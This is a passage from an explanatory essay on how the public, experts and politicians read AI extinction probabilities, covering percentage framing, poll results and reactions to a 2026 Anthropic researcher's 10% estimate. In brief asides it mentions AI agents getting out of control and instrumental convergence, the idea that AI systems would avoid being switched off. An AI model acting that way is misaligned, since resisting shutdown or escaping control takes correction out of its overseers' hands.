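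But Friedman and colleagues also found that when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. Numbers may therefore help an audience more than they help a commentator who has to invent a p(doom) on the spot. Training may reduce the problem. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

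### What a bare percentage leaves out

A precise percentage can still leave people unsure what it is a percentage of. One 2024 news report took the median estimate of 5% to mean that about 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction, which makes the worried researchers sound like a small fringe. But more than a third of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%, whichever question they answered.

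IT Brew's *Researchers guess likelihood of your AI nightmares coming true* called the 5% an "average estimate". Many readers will take that to be the mean, but the survey's means were all higher. The article then asked whether 5% was good or bad news, and Katja Grace answered that it was "totally bad news". The question is reasonable, because 5% is a low chance of rain but an appalling chance of dying from a meal, and readers given no comparison have to decide for themselves whether the number is high.

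Comparing AI with aircraft corrects the impression that any single-digit percentage is negligible, without changing the estimate. In September 2026, the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Halving the risk to 5% would hardly make the announcement more acceptable.

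But an airline's accident rate comes from counting crashes over a very large number of flights, whereas the AI figure is the median of many personal judgments about something that has never happened. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Someone who hears it as an engineering failure rate will think researchers know more than they do.

This objection is a good reason not to treat the AI figure as a measurement, but a weak reason to worry less. The real risk could be higher or lower than 5%, and passengers would not feel safer if they learned that the airline had no accident records because nobody had flown the aircraft before. Boeing's admission that it doesn't know how to make the plane safe may influence people's reactions more than the one-in-ten figure.

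A 5% risk of a crash on each flight is unthinkable partly because flights are repeated. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would lose about 50 aircraft daily. Extinction can happen only once, so a closer comparison is a single flight carrying everyone.

Axios adds that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a drug or a nuclear reactor. Whether a drug's risk is acceptable depends on the alternative, and a patient with a fatal illness may reasonably accept a treatment with a 5% chance of killing them. People who expect AI to cure diseases may see its risks the same way. But the patient chooses to take the risk, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no say in whether companies build the technology.

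### 5%, 1 in 20 and a 95% chance of survival

These three expressions are arithmetically equivalent if survival means only that AI does not cause extinction. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that people interpret a 10% chance of dying more negatively than a 90% chance of surviving, and they advise authors to consider reporting both. Mandel and Irwin's result does not rule out this effect, because they asked what probability the analyst meant. A person can give the same answer for both descriptions and still find one more alarming.

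There is less evidence on how people react to hearing "1 in 20". The graduates who gave far lower estimates in the "1 in X" format were producing their own numbers, not responding to one they were given. The nearest evidence comes from a study of cancer treatment by Knapp and colleagues (2016), which Mandel and Irwin summarise. Patients' information described side effects with a phrase like "up to 1 in 10", either alone or with a word such as "common" added. People tended to overestimate the risk in both cases, but by far more with the word. Adding a label such as "a real possibility" to "1 in 20" could have a similar effect, although Mandel and Irwin found no such harm from combining words and numbers.

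None of these experiments concerned AI. The survival version has another flaw when applied to AI, because "a 95% chance of survival" sounds like a 95% chance that things go well. In the AI Impacts question about five outcomes, the 95% not assigned to the extremely bad outcome included one that was bad, but not extremely so.

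## How the public, experts and policymakers have reacted

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X. Axios reported that the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

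Other well-known people had already given figures like this. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk had given estimates as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". More than a third of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey had also given estimates of at least 10%.

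### Why this estimate drew more attention

The source probably helped, because Hubinger still worked at the company whose technology he was describing, and he added that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. The timing helped too, because Coxon's resignation had already drawn a huge audience and Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Hubinger's wording was also plainer than most, since "kill all humans" leaves much less room for interpretation than "really, really badly".

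His estimate is more extreme than it looks because it covers only ten years. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over that period is about 1.05% a year. AI Impacts asked researchers about the next 100 years, and their median answer of 5% works out to about 0.05% a year, a twentieth as much. That question also covered permanent disempowerment, so the gap for extinction alone is probably wider. A risk within ten years also falls within most listeners' lifetimes.

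Nobody has tested how much each of these factors contributed to the reaction. Coxon's post may have caused most of it, and the phrase that spread from the post doesn't include a percentage.

Some listeners will also have missed the conditions attached to the estimate. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the 10% applied to a future without proper safeguards. Neither point is in the headline. If proper safeguards would remove nearly all the danger and have an even chance of being in place, the overall risk is about 5%. Someone who saw only the headline could therefore believe the overall risk is 10%, twice that figure, even before overweighting or underweighting it.

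### The polls that followed

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Asked about the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

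Several pollsters also asked about the pace of development, but they offered different choices:

| Poll (2026) | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | AI is "good enough" and development should pause: 48%; continue: 31% |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | Stop until safety can be evaluated: 30%; slow down: 47% |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Development is "too fast": 64%; "about right": 27%; "too slow": 8% |

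The Quinnipiac figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the AP-NORC figures from Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Politico's respondents had to choose between pausing and carrying on, and 48% chose to pause. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead, and more chose that than chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico's 48% therefore probably includes many people who would have settled for less than a pause. The Politico wording also combined a pause with the idea that AI is already good enough, which some people who want a pause may not believe.

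On 10 September, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". People who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 60% might both answer "realistic", so the results can't be used to tell them apart.

### Did the 10% estimate cause the concern?

These polls cannot settle that question, partly because so much else was happening. By the time Public First began its survey, Amodei had published an essay calling on American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed it. There was also news about AI agents getting out of control, which Quinnipiac cited as background to its own poll. To isolate the effect of the number, a pollster would have to show it to only a random half of the respondents.

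Concern was also high in earlier polls. Yahoo and YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults on 23–27 October 2025, and Android Central's headline on the results was that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In Britain, an earlier December YouGov poll of 1,287 adults found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Quinnipiac's September 2026 figure for concern about human survival, 73%, is no higher, although it comes from a different country and a different question.

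Polls that repeat the same question give better comparisons. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The question wasn't about extinction, but the result suggests that people did not become more negative about AI in general in September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about extinction in 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among American liberals and barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Most of that period came before Hubinger's statement, and if rising expert estimates had been the main cause, we would expect concern to have risen somewhat among conservatives too.

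Polls about extinction can also produce high percentages for almost any threat. In an earlier YouGov poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, 44% of American respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Some respondents may say "somewhat likely" when they mean only that they can imagine it happening.

The order of the nine threats changed somewhat when the question was about concern instead of likelihood. People asked how concerned they are about extinction may report how much the outcome would upset them or how much it worries them given its probability. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could truthfully answer "very concerned" in the first sense and "not very concerned" in the second. High concern in such a poll is therefore weak evidence of probability neglect.

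### What "moderate risk" means

Of Politico's answers, "almost certain" is the easiest to translate into a percentage and compare with the experts' figures, since the American intelligence scale puts it at 95–99%. Unless the 17% who chose it were using the phrase very loosely, they believed the probability was far higher than Hubinger's estimate, rather than accepting his estimate and overweighting it.

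"Moderate" has no such definition. Neither the intelligence scale nor the IPCC's includes it, and "risk" can refer to how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might call the risk moderate because everyone would die, or very small because 5% is a low number. The answers also depend on which options the poll offers. A middle option attracts people who are unsure, and if Public First had added an option between "moderate" and "very small", some of the 26% would probably have chosen it.

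Surveys that ask for a number avoid this problem but have the difficulties with percentages described earlier. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that the most common public estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was around 1%, while the median was around 15%. Many people gave almost the lowest whole number available, and a long tail of others gave far higher ones. This split resembles the one in the insurance experiments, but it is in what people believe and does not yet show what decision weights they use.

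If public estimates were still similar in September 2026, about half of Americans already believed the risk was higher than 10%, and Hubinger's number alone could have reassured them. The comparison is inexact because his estimate had a short deadline. Still, many people were probably less surprised by the number than by learning that someone building the technology believed it.

### Newcomers, experts and persuasion

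A 2026 study of an event at Harvard comes closer to measuring persuasion because it matched the answers of 89 attendees. Newcomers came to see the risk as higher, but self-described experts did not. We would expect this if newcomers were learning something, since their earlier views rested on little information and new arguments could change them a lot, while the experts had probably heard the arguments already. The experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had hardly changed their views after four months.

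The attendees had chosen to come, so the result may not hold for people with no interest in AI. The result also covers only what newcomers believe, not how much weight they give those beliefs.

### Belief without priority

People who think an AI catastrophe is likely may still not treat it as a priority. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

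It goes too far to say that these voters don't care, because each could choose only two issues, and someone struggling with rent may reasonably choose problems that are already here. A voter who expects extinction in 200 years might also see no reason to make it an election issue. But some of the 27% probably didn't mean "likely" in a sense that would affect their choices, much as a quarter of Americans presumably don't plan around an alien invasion.

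A message test from November 2025, with 1,063 respondents, also suggests that warning of extinction is a weak way to mobilise people, since existential risk performed worst of the messages tested. Its authors have an advocacy role, which matters because whoever runs such a test decides how each message is written. A badly written paragraph about extinction could score worse than a good one about jobs even if extinction were the stronger subject. The test also predates September 2026, when much better-known people began delivering the same message.

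Neither result shows that people give small probabilities too little weight. The voters Jain describes said extinction was likely, so treating a small probability as zero can't explain their inaction.

### Dividing resources among risks

An experiment by Adam Elga and colleagues (2025) worked around the lack of a benchmark for extinction by having 2,072 participants divide resources among several risks to survival. Some divisions give a better chance of surviving than others, however bad one thinks extinction would be. Participants responded poorly to differences in probability.

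A made-up example shows why those differences matter. Suppose a civilisation faces two independent dangers, one with a 40% chance of destroying it and the other with a 5% chance. It survives only if it escapes both, so its chance is 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. It can afford to remove four percentage points of risk in total:

| Allocation | Chance of surviving |
| --- | --- |
| All four points from the 5% risk | 0.60 × 0.99 = 59.4% |
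| Two points from each | 0.62 × 0.97 = 60.1% |
| All four points from the 40% risk | 0.64 × 0.95 = 60.8% |

Concentrating resources on the larger danger is better than splitting them equally, even though an equal split looks fair and prudent. Protection against the small risk helps only if the civilisation also survives the large one, which happens 60% of the time, while protection against the large risk helps 95% of the time. The difference would be much greater if the same effort halved either risk: survival would be 76% after halving the larger risk and 58.5% after halving the smaller.

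This is better evidence of insensitivity to probability than any of the polls, because believing that extinction is infinitely bad wouldn't justify a poor allocation. It doesn't show that fear is the cause. The best division isn't obvious without multiplying, so some participants may have cared about the probabilities but miscalculated, as Oprea argues people do with lotteries. Real decisions about AI are harder, since nobody knows by how many percentage points a given amount of money would reduce the risk.

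### Experts who disagree, and experts who keep building

*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

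Some experts may therefore dismiss the risk because they don't know the main arguments for it. Their dismissal would then reflect how likely they think a catastrophe is, not how much weight they give to a small probability. But the causation could run the other way, because researchers who find the subject implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. Familiarity with a theory also doesn't make it true. The Harvard result gives some support to the first explanation, at least for newcomers, who changed their views when they encountered the arguments.

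Security specialists responded differently in September 2026. They argued that incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). A person can hold that view with almost any estimate of extinction risk, because the recorded incidents justify the oversight on their own.

People who put the risk at 10% or more and still build AI are harder to understand. To outsiders, they can seem not to believe their own number or to give it almost no weight. Coxon and Hubinger apparently agree about the danger, yet one resigned and the other stayed.

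They may disagree about what staying achieves. Suppose Hubinger thinks his safety research lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation, an overwhelming reason to stay. If his presence instead helps Anthropic go faster and raises the risk by the same amount, he has an equally strong reason to leave. Both calculations come out the same whether the total risk is 5% or 20%.

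A company can reason in a similar way. If its leaders expect competitors to build the same systems less carefully, they may keep going while wishing that everyone would slow down. Amodei, Musk and Altman have all called for slower development. This reasoning is also convenient for people who stand to become rich from AI. Their behaviour could reflect a sincere belief about competitors, self-interest or both, so we can infer little from it about how they weigh a 10% risk.

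### Politicians and percentages

Policymakers have said much less about probabilities. Lina Khan, the former US trade regulator, gave her 15% estimate as an optimist, whereas Hubinger's "over 10%" includes that figure but came across as a warning. The contrast suggests that people learn little from a percentage unless the speaker also says what they think should follow from it.

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further than most by proposing a ban on superintelligence, and in September 2026 he was convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". His proposal doesn't depend on a particular probability of catastrophe, since a person could support it with an estimate of 1% or oppose it as unenforceable with an estimate of 20%.

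President Trump has dismissed the warnings about existential risk, and he has also opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. These are different objections. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary puts its probability near zero, and evidence about AI systems might change their mind. Someone who fears China more could believe the risk is 5% and still refuse to slow down, because they think Chinese companies would create the same risk anyway. That person would be more interested in a treaty China would keep than in a better estimate of the risk.

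These are anecdotes about three politicians, who choose their words partly for voters and allies. The experiment with national security professionals, in which numbers made participants more cautious, is better evidence of how officials respond to probabilities, although it wasn't about AI.

### Other reasons for dismissing the risk

Distrust is one of the most plausible reasons for ignoring an estimate like Hubinger's. In the Politico poll, 26% of respondents thought AI leaders warn of extinction to make their products look more powerful, while about half thought the leaders believed their warnings. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust doesn't always lead people to dismiss the risk. Someone who thinks these companies are reckless may ignore the number and worry more because such companies control the technology.

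Others don't believe the scenario will happen. In the October 2025 poll, 61% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. Someone who firmly holds that view is being consistent when they give no weight to a forecast about superintelligence. Repeating the 10% estimate won't change their mind, but an argument about what AI can already do might.

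People can also seem indifferent to AI catastrophe because they have competing priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job may care about extinction but still spend his effort on the more immediate threat to his job.

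A sense that nothing can be done is harder to find in polls. Landymore describes the 17% who think AI is "almost certain" to destroy humanity as fatalistic, but people can give a high estimate without having given up. Pollsters would need to check whether this group supports a pause as often as everyone else. If they support it less, they may think it is too late, and it would be useful to tell them whether a pause could work.
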